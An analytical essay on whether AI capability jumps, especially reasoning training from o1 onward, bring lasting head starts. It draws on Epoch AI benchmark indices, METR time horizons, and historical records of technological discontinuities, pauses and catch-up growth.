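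### Gains added after training

A company can also improve a model it has already trained. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for doing this, including Toolformer's use of a calculator and search engine. They sorted the techniques into five groups: using tools, writing better prompts, putting the model inside a program that calls it repeatedly, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better data for further training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores as much as training with five times the compute would have, and some raised them as much as training with more than twenty times the compute. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

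These figures are rougher than those from pre-training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments but worked from published scores, often on a single kind of task. Readers also can't safely multiply the gains together, for the same reason that the MIT group couldn't. A calculator and a prompt that asks for written steps both help with arithmetic, so a model that has one gains less from the other. Choosing the best of 50 answers takes about 50 times as much compute as generating one, so it may be worth more to a researcher with one hard problem than to a company with millions of customers.

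The 2023 figures describe the models of that time. Developers have since built many of the techniques into ordinary training. Current models write out their steps without a special prompt, so adding one now helps less. The gain remains because every later model starts with it.

Later measurements are scarce. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2025 that reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, though it made answers much longer. Companies publish too little about their spending on reasoning training for anyone to work out a trend, and Forethought knows of no study that measures how such gains change with scale. Forethought suspects that the gains grow with scale, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model does when it succeeds, and a model that never solves a problem has nothing to learn from. On this view, someone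 who had tried reasoning training on a much weaker model would have seen little improvement and might well have given up.

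## Did reasoning training cause a passing jump or a faster trend?

Reasoning training starts from a language model that has finished pre-training. Developers often train the model on examples of good reasoning first. They then give it hard problems with answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics or programs that must pass a set of tests, and the model writes many long attempts at each. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The finished model writes at length before it answers, so it needs more compute for every question.

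Reasoning training did not require new chips. OpenAI probably built o1-preview, the model that made the method famous, from GPT-4o. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview that September. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the early reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

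More is known about DeepSeek's R1. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, its reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of what DeepSeek had used to pre-train V3, and cost about $1 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about ten days on the 2,048 chips that had trained V3. Leading companies often spend tens of millions of dollars pre-training a single model, according to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*.

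Nvidia used even less compute. Its reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in July 2024, took under 1% of the model's original training compute. The resulting model, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, had benchmark scores comparable to those of o1 and R1. But Nvidia had first trained it on reasoning written by R1, so the 1% figure mainly shows how little compute it took to copy the improvement. Finding the improvement took more effort. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, and Epoch AI notes that the published figures leave out the experiments a developer runs to learn which problems and rewards work.

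### From o1 to its imitators

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to compare each reasoning model with the closest model from the same developer that had no reasoning training.

| Reasoning model | Released | Score | Comparison model | Score | Difference |
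|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.2 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 128.9 | 6.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.8 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 136.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.1 | 7.5 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 137.4 | 9.4 |
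| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.1 | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.4 | 4.7 |

Some of these pairs make better comparisons than others. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o3 came from GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. DeepSeek's small difference is misleading because V3 had already received some of the benefit of reasoning training. The V3 in the table is an update from two months after R1, and even the original V3 had learned partly from the output of an early version of R1.

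OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, ten weeks after o1. It had no reasoning training but probably used more training compute than o1, and it scored 137.2, five points lower. At that time, applying a better method to an existing model raised scores more than building a bigger model did.

Rivals caught up quickly. R1 passed o1-preview a little over four months after o1-preview's release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 in under four months, xAI's Grok 4 passed o3 in twelve weeks, and Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 in three and a half months. Some of the margins between these models' scores are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but the lags are all similar.

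The index was rising by about 8 points a year before reasoning models, so o1's 12.5-point gain equaled about nineteen months of growth at that rate. OpenAI's head start was far shorter than that, and in the simplest model it limits how much sooner the discovery could have made any ability available. If rivals would have made the same discovery on their own four months later, OpenAI's brought no ability forward by more than four months. But rivals might have taken longer on their own than they actually did, because from September 2024 they knew that the method worked and could see roughly what it did.

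### How much compute was the method worth?

The estimate that reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute comes from a simple calculation by Epoch AI. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. For the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain, with a central value of about tenfold.

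Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the training from the effect of writing more. The two effects were about equal, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as the older Claude. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, so the full improvement needed roughly 20 to 60 times as much text per answer. OpenAI could release o1 immediately, but it would have needed much more hardware to give every ChatGPT user the long answers.

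The gain also depended on the task. With its longest thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock version of the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models were hardly better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, and OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview improved little on personal writing and editing.

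The obvious explanation is that developers can most easily train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. This doesn't fit every case, since o1 and o3-mini also beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers. Most benchmark questions have checkable answers, so a survey of benchmarks will tend to make reasoning training look more widely effective than it is.

These estimates are rough because few models had published compute figures and nobody knows for certain which model each reasoning model came from. The index gives a partial check. If effective compute was growing tenfold a year, o1's nineteen months of progress would correspond to a gain of about 36x, which is above Epoch AI's central figure but within its range.

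### Did the index return to its old line?

After a jump, progress can stall until the old trend catches up, continue at the old pace from the higher level, or speed up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Starting from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.3 in April 2024, these paths give quite different scores by mid-September 2026.

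| Path from April 2024 | Best score in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Old pace, with any jump absorbed | 147 |
| Old pace, on a line raised to pass through o1 | 156 |
| 15 points a year | 164 |
| Actual best score | 166 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index on 16 September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Its actual score is nineteen points above the old line and about ten above the parallel one.

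Epoch AI fitted the figure of 15 points a year to data that already included most of 2025, so later scores are a fairer test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. From there, the best score would have reached 166.4 by mid-September 2026 at 15 points a year, but only 160.6 at the old pace. Scores published ten months apart may not be perfectly comparable, but an error of five points is unlikely.

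Noise can easily make a trend appear to bend, and people have looked for this bend in several ways. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the index and found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024. The same method showed a 40% speedup in October 2024 when applied to METR's time horizon, described below.

The April date is five months before o1-preview's release, which makes the acceleration harder to attribute to reasoning training, but the method may have produced a date that is too early. If scores jump in the autumn and rise faster from then on, two joined lines can fit them only by starting the steeper line too early. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that looking for a single breakpoint is a simplification, since real accelerations may be more gradual.

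Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date, to the early part of a series. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. They did this for the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code.

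On the first three, fitting separate lines to models with and without reasoning training gave the best predictions. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, which means both a jump and a faster trend. But several curves that steepen smoothly predicted nearly as well, so the data can't show exactly how fast progress has become.

Splitting models by type may also exaggerate the difference in slope. Once reasoning training worked, companies had little reason to put their best efforts into models without it, so the trend line for those models would have flattened anyway. But some later models without reasoning training learned from text that reasoning models had written, which would raise that line. The comparison of best scores over time avoids both problems and still shows growth nearly doubling.

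WeirdML V2 showed constant growth. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for those conditions. If reasoning training mainly improved what it directly rewarded, one would expect constant growth here. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a moderate change.

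### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is easier to interpret than an index. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve for an agent's chance of success, which falls as tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long GPT-5 spends on them.

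From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR fitted three curves to the data up to March 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Whitfill and colleagues also treat growth as constant over the whole period, alongside steady growth in compute. These are the best-known analyses that find no break, but most of their data comes from before reasoning training. A break near the end of a long series has little effect on the overall fit.

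ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked at shorter periods. The doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was possible if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. They did scale it up, and progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

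In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. This alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, according to the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Growth looked about a quarter faster although the models hadn't changed. That is a sizeable effect compared with an estimated acceleration of 40%. Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, counts only from 2024 and gives a still faster rate of about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold before.

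Minutes are also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. The reanalysis found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

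Leading models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed in those years is an artefact. The same finding implies that once models' horizons passed 30 minutes, each doubling should have become harder and growth should have slowed. Growth sped up in 2025 instead, which makes that year's progress more impressive.

By 2026 the measure had too few long tasks for the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, while the old trend implied somewhat under 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had an estimated horizon of about twelve hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

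On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's next version, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that needs judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and considered none of the designs useful.

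Companies' own measurements raise a similar doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. So the evidence for a faster trend is good for well-defined programming and mathematics, but much weaker for ordinary research work.

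### What a steeper trend does to a head start

The simplest model leaves later growth unchanged. Suppose instead that an idea raises the rate of growth from r₁ to r₂ on the day somebody starts to use it. A head start of d then gives d more time at the faster rate, and every later level arrives sooner by

d × (1 − r₁/r₂)

If progress sped up from 8 to 15 points a year and the leader had a four-month head start, it would stay a little under two months ahead even after every rival had the method. This is an upper limit for a four-month head start, because the calculation attributes the whole acceleration to reasoning training.

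It also assumes that the idea permanently raises the growth rate. If progress is faster only because companies are scaling up reasoning training from a very low starting point, the advance disappears when they finish, since both histories end up with the same amount of reasoning training. In 2025 there were good reasons to expect this.

### The slowdown that people expected

In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and said it had used ten times as much training compute, which almost certainly refers to reasoning training. Each tenfold increase in that compute raised AIME scores by about the same amount.

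Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long the compute used for reasoning training could keep growing tenfold every few months. R1's reinforcement learning had used a few hundred times less compute than the largest training runs. At that rate, reasoning training would catch up with total training compute within about a year, and after that it could grow only as fast as the total, around fourfold a year. Progress might then slow too, though Epoch AI allowed that it might not if most of the gains had come from better data and algorithms.

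*METR time horizons now 10x year* similarly predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that the acceleration could be temporary because companies were scaling up expensive methods from very low baselines.

The part about compute must be broadly right. If compute had kept growing tenfold every four months from R1's level, a training run would have used 6 × 10^28 operations by September 2026, over a hundred times what xAI used to train Grok 4. At the speeds assumed earlier, OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 would have needed almost three years for one such run. Growth can't have continued at that rate, though companies haven't published enough to show when it slowed.

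Progress on the index didn't slow. The best score rose about 15.8 points a year between o1-preview and Gemini 3 Pro, and about 14.5 a year from then until GPT-6 Astra, a difference well within the error of the scores. The prediction of a slower pace by 2027 can't be judged for another year, but the slowdown that seemed likely in 2026 had not appeared by September.

Either reasoning training kept producing gains after its easiest growth was over, or something else replaced it as the source of growth. The index can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for the formula above. If the faster growth of 2026 had other causes that would have arrived anyway, OpenAI's early discovery contributed nothing to it.

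### What else changed at the same time?

Training compute is a poor explanation for the first acceleration, because it had been growing quickly and fairly steadily for years, and steady growth in an input shouldn't make the output accelerate. Compute spent on answering questions is harder to rule out, because models began writing far longer answers in the same few months. Epoch AI treats longer answers, heavier use of reinforcement learning and written reasoning as changes its method can't separate.

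The effect of better data is just as hard to separate from that of reasoning training, since reasoning models produce the data. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on R1's output, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on o3-mini's. Microsoft then needed a reinforcement-learning stage that used less than 0.01% of the original training compute. Some of the progress in the index after 2024 therefore comes from training on reasoning models' output, which is an effect of the discovery of reasoning training rather than a separate cause of progress.

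Popst points out that the index began rising faster in 2024, at least eighteen months before AI systems were much help to researchers in the laboratories, so AI assistance can't have caused that change. It may well explain a good part of the growth since late 2025.

The best evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period already includes the arrival of reasoning models, so this would be a second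 acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

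The acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer, and the best public score on Epoch AI's index shows little sign of acceleration up to September. In November 2025 Anthropic's best model was four points behind Google's, so part of Anthropic's rapid progress since then may have come from catching up.

The question came up again after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a class of model larger than Opus, in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, suggests that it may have used more compute than the company's trend predicts, in which case later models could fall back to a slower pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the points well. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but a year of data from one company is too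 little to tell how much of the rise is a jump and how much is a trend.

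## What happened after sudden jumps in other technologies?

The latest jumps in AI are too recent for anyone to know how long their effects will last, but older technologies have decades or centuries of records that show what happened after a jump.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

The main collection of records on sudden jumps in technology is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and colleagues kept adding to until 2020. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from building heights to the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

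The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. In their example, a record that had been rising by two units a year went from 600 to 800 units in the past five years. At the old pace, that increase would have taken 100 years, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that no plausible continuation of the old trend could have produced it. Ten events were both large and robust.

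| Event | Year | Record | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 |
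| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace and colleagues found a large, robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, but the share for technology in general is probably lower. They chose trends that they or others suspected of containing a jump, and offered a bounty for suggestions.

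Not every jump needed a sudden discovery. Early aeroplanes steadily got faster and flew farther, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. They first managed this in 1919, and the record jumped that day because of sixteen years of gradual improvement.

The years in the table correspond to L/r in the simplest model of a head start, which is the time ordinary growth would need to add as much as the jump did. They don't measure d, the time until somebody else would have done the same thing. The two can differ greatly. The 1858 telegraph cable was equivalent to more than 2,000 years of progress in ships, but it failed in less than a month, and messages went by sea again until a new cable opened in 1866. If the second cable would have come in 1866 anyway, the first one's head start was eight years.

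### Records that stood for decades

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's Great Eastern was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, no ship was longer until 1899, none had a greater gross tonnage until 1901, and none could carry more passengers until 1913. The ship lost money from the start. Its American voyage brought in $120,000, but its owners had expected $700,000. Its double hull, now compulsory for safety, didn't appear in another ship for several decades.

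Other shipbuilders seem to have carried on much as they would have without the Great Eastern, and reached its size when larger ships made commercial sense. That makes it a good example of an absorbed jump. AI Impacts's figure of 400 years is a poor guide to how long the absorption took, because it assumes that ships would keep growing by a constant percentage. British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in about 1869. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 years early in tonnage. Other ships took about 40 years to catch up, so both curves gave poor estimates.

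The record for the tallest structure rose quickly for about a century after the Pyramid of Djoser, then stood for nearly four thousand years. Before Djoser, the tallest structures had taken some seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. Djoser's pyramid reached 62.5 metres, and the Egyptians then broke the record four more times, reaching 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

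Even then, height had not returned to its old trend. At the percentage growth rate from before Djoser, builders would have needed almost 18,000 years to get from 13 metres to 146.5 metres. A technology can therefore stay far above its old trend after a jump, even while progress stops altogether.

### Jumps that began faster progress

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists explained the effect in 1957 and later took their theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins. In 1986 researchers found superconductivity at around that limit in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. A related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, worked above 90 kelvins the next year, and by 1988 the record was around 125.

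The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year and now rose by 5.7. The jump came from a new family of materials with many members left to try, and each discovery helped chemists find others. The family was limited, though, so once chemists had tried its promising members, they would have had the same list whether or not they had found the family a year early. If the faster rate had instead continued indefinitely, the formula for an idea that raises the rate of growth implies that finding the family a year early would have let them reach every later temperature about eleven months early.

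In a quick look at the 38 trends in the collection, the researchers found 15 in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of those 15, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. Twenty trends had a jump of ten years or more, so well over half of the trends with a jump also changed pace at one.

Part of this overlap may come from the method. Suppose a record has been rising by one unit a year and starts rising smoothly by ten. If the next measurement comes three years later, it will be 30 units higher. That would have taken 30 years at the old rate, so it counts as a jump of 27 years, although nothing happened suddenly. When measurements are far apart, a change of pace will often show up as a jump. The researchers wanted somebody to check the pattern before relying on it.

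Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found similar accelerations by looking at new methods instead of jumps:

| New method | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre (capacity times distance) | 6 years | 2 years |
| Laser (intensity of light) | about 10 years | 6 months, for over 15 years |
| Steamship (speed across the Atlantic) | about 300 years | about 50 years |

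The first version of a new method is usually poor, and Korzekwa thinks this helps explain the rapid progress afterwards, because many easy improvements remain. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save its first patient. In such cases there was hardly any immediate jump, and the benefit came from later improvements.

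Exceptions include computer hardware, which has improved smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology, and nuclear weapons, which were powerful from the first test because the Manhattan Project needed a usable bomb. Korzekwa gives a roughly even chance that at least one of the four patterns in the essay is mostly wrong. Most of the examples also came from the same search for suspected jumps, so they aren't independent evidence.

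Korzekwa deliberately left out record ships and buildings. Their builders mostly used known methods and available materials, and only the willingness to pay was new. This explains the contrast between the Great Eastern and the superconductors fairly well. Paying for one enormous ship doesn't make the next one any easier to build, but other people can improve on a new method.

### Chess and image recognition

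AI Impacts included two trends from AI itself, and neither contained a jump of ten years.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a competition for labelling photographs with an error rate of 16.4%. Every other team since the competition began in 2010 had an error rate of at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend in the error rate, four years ahead of the trend in its logarithm, and six years ahead of the trend in its reciprocal. Two earlier years of results are too few to tell which estimate is right.

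The chess record is much longer. From 1984 the Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another on standard computers and published their ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best rating usually rose steadily, but in 2008 it jumped by as much as it normally rose in four years. The best rating rose 303 points when a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved to faster computers. The average program gained 120 points at the same time, so hardware probably accounts for about 120 of the 303 points.

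The years after 2008 show what an absorbed jump looks like:

| End of year | Best rating | Rating expected from growth between 1984 and 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2935 | 2935 |
| 2008 | 3238 | 2992 |
| 2010 | 3227 | 3105 |
| 2013 | 3241 | 3275 |
| 2018 | 3502 | 3559 |

The best rating hardly moved for five years, by which time the old trend had caught up. Both the jump and the stall would have been smaller if the testers had upgraded their processors every year. They had used the same type since 2001, so switching to a new one added several years of hardware progress at once, and they then kept the new one until after 2016.

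Progress can be smooth even when there is an overhang. Chess had an overhang of about ten years, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, but programmers used it up through many small improvements.

### Does a large advance slow later ones?

A researcher at AI Impacts tried to answer this question for technology in general by comparing two simple models of progress, and described the attempt in a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*.

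In the trend model, the quality of AI at time t is a random draw from a bell curve centred on

G₀e^(At)

where G₀ is the starting level and A the rate of growth. An unusually good result is just a lucky draw, and it has no effect on the draws that follow. If the centre rises by 10% a year and somebody produces a result 60% above it, the centre takes about five years to get there. Until then progress will seem slow.

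In the accumulation model, each day brings a small chance of an advance, which multiplies quality by a random amount. After a large advance, growth continues from the new level at the same percentage rate as before, so quality reaches every later level sooner and does not return to a central trend.

The researcher concluded that a large advance seems to have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress, which favours the accumulation model. But in the sentence before that conclusion, the researcher reports finding no evidence that the size of an advance was independent of the time since the last one. Read literally, this is nearly the opposite, because the accumulation model predicts independence. The earlier sentence probably contains a slip, since the conclusion is stated plainly and begins with "in other words".

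Even on that reading, the result is weak. The researcher called the work "super preliminary", described the data as limited and probably incomplete, and had not done any remotely rigorous statistics. There could still have been a slowdown, as there was in chess after 2008, even if a small, noisy collection of data didn't show one. The data also came mostly from technologies in steady exponential growth, where a limited pool of ideas would not yet have started to run out.

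A better version of the test could show whether progress returns to its old trend after a jump, but it would not settle whether head starts fade. AI can stay above its old trend long after a head start has ended, and the accumulation model leaves out anyone who would have made the same advance later.

### Catch-up after a pause

A deliberate pause could also create an overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense, which doesn't require a new idea. Suppose governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips kept improving. When the ban ended, developers could train on far more compute than before, and capabilities might jump to where they would have been without the ban.

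AI Impacts describes two extreme possibilities for what happens after a pause. Developers might return at once to an underlying curve, or they might resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. The result would probably be in between, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and because better AI brings in revenue, staff and investment that they would lose by pausing. How much developers catch up also determines whether a leading company that pauses alone permanently loses its lead.

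In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for catch-up growth in several hundred graphs, including the AI Impacts collection and a database of 135 cost and production histories. To count as an example, a graph had to show a clear trend, an interruption from outside and then unusually fast growth.

The closest case was the land speed record. It made no significant progress between 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could get them only after 1958. Once racers put them in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the level projected from the 1920–1940 trend.

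Optical fibre had the graph that looked most like catch-up, but no outside event had caused the pause. The next generation of cables needed three technical changes to work together, so it arrived late and then brought a larger improvement than usual. The pause caused by America's ban on alcohol, from 1920 to 1933, did come from outside, but Heninger found no usable figures for production costs. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

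Heninger therefore answered "No" to the question in the title, and gave some reasons. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Investors leave a banned industry quickly, and skilled people are slow to return. Chips might also improve more slowly during a ban on AI, since AI developers are among the main buyers.

Several commenters thought "No" was too strong. One asked why land speed didn't count, and another thought most of the examples were good cases of overhang. A third pointed to the treaties that limited warships between the world wars. By their count, America's aircraft carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, though another commenter attributed this growth to the war. Heninger then found tonnage figures that seemed to show catch-up for the American navy and perhaps the Italian, but for no other great power. A naval-history blogger persuaded Heninger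 not to trust the figures, since some appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten.

A bigger problem is that the article describes hardly any technologies that an outside force stopped and later allowed to resume, and only those can test the argument. One partial case of catch-up among so few is little evidence of how often catch-up happens.

### Why a pause is different from an early idea

Both arguments involve hardware that could do more than it is doing. In a pause, however, all developers stop, so afterwards none of them has the methods they would have found in that time. Suppose hardware grows 3.3-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year. A two-year ban on all progress would prevent about a hundredfold increase in effective compute. When the ban ended, additional chips could restore a factor of about 11 at once, but developers would still have to find the ninefold improvement in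 methods.

Heninger found little catch-up after pauses, but this is poor evidence that a head start from an early idea lasts. People who left the industry or lost their funding during a pause can't catch up quickly. When one developer has an idea early, its rivals keep working, and the head start ends when they find the same idea. A competitor with a full laboratory can often do that quickly.

### How much does this tell us about AI?

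The AI Impacts trends with the most jumps measured product features that are seldom the main goal, such as the size of ships or the height of towers. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends that came closer to measuring what people wanted from a product averaged 0.3 jumps, none of them large. AI companies work hard on the abilities that benchmarks test, so the lower figure is the better starting point for AI.

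A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* considered whether AI might be more like big ships than lasers, in that it would mostly be a scaled-up version of what already exists. The commenter doubted this because the abilities people worry about are worth much more than a tall building. But even valuable technologies can develop slowly. Scepticism and misunderstanding delayed the development of penicillin for ten years.

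The study's cut-off of ten years' progress is also far too high for AI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ten years of progress would be a ten-billionfold gain. Grace and colleagues would not have counted OpenAI's o1 as a jump, because it was only nineteen months of progress. But o1 does fit Korzekwa's pattern of a modest first version followed by quick improvement, since the full version's gain was about twice the preview's.

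## Can a temporary jump speed up later progress?

If the researcher's company spends its extra income on chips during the six-month head start, or uses its better models to find other ideas, it keeps those gains after rivals find her original idea in July.

### Better products bring in money for hardware

Epoch AI argued that efficient methods would increase the demand for chips, although many commentators expected the opposite when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Better methods make very large training runs more attractive, because the same money buys a better model, and they make AI cheaper to use. If the price halves and customers more than double their use, they spend more in total. This is most likely where AI can replace something else they pay for, such as human labour.

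Epoch AI reports that the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance fell about threefold a year while spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold, so better methods don't always reduce spending. These figures don't show how much of the rise better methods caused, since investors might have bought nearly as many chips if methods had improved more slowly. By contrast, Epoch AI notes that spending on computers as a share of GDP rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one. Epoch AI thinks spending on AI could avoid a similar decline if AI takes over human work. Pay accounts for about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware for only about 0.6%, so there is room for a hundredfold increase.

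A company can turn money into compute within weeks if it can find chips to rent. At the end of 2025, five leading developers used only about 6 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running, which left about 10 million they could bid for. But renting a chip takes it away from another user. The total supply can grow only if manufacturers can make more chips and data centres have power for them, and new factories and power plants take years to build. The extra income from a six-month head start will therefore mostly change who uses the chips that were already going to be made.

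How long the company benefits depends on whether the extra funding continues. Suppose it has 115 units of compute in July instead of 100, and its compute would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year. If it bought the extra 15 units with a one-off windfall, a year later it has 345 units instead of 330, which puts it about two weeks ahead of where it would have been. If impressed investors keep giving it enough to own 15% more compute than it otherwise would, it stays about six weeks ahead.

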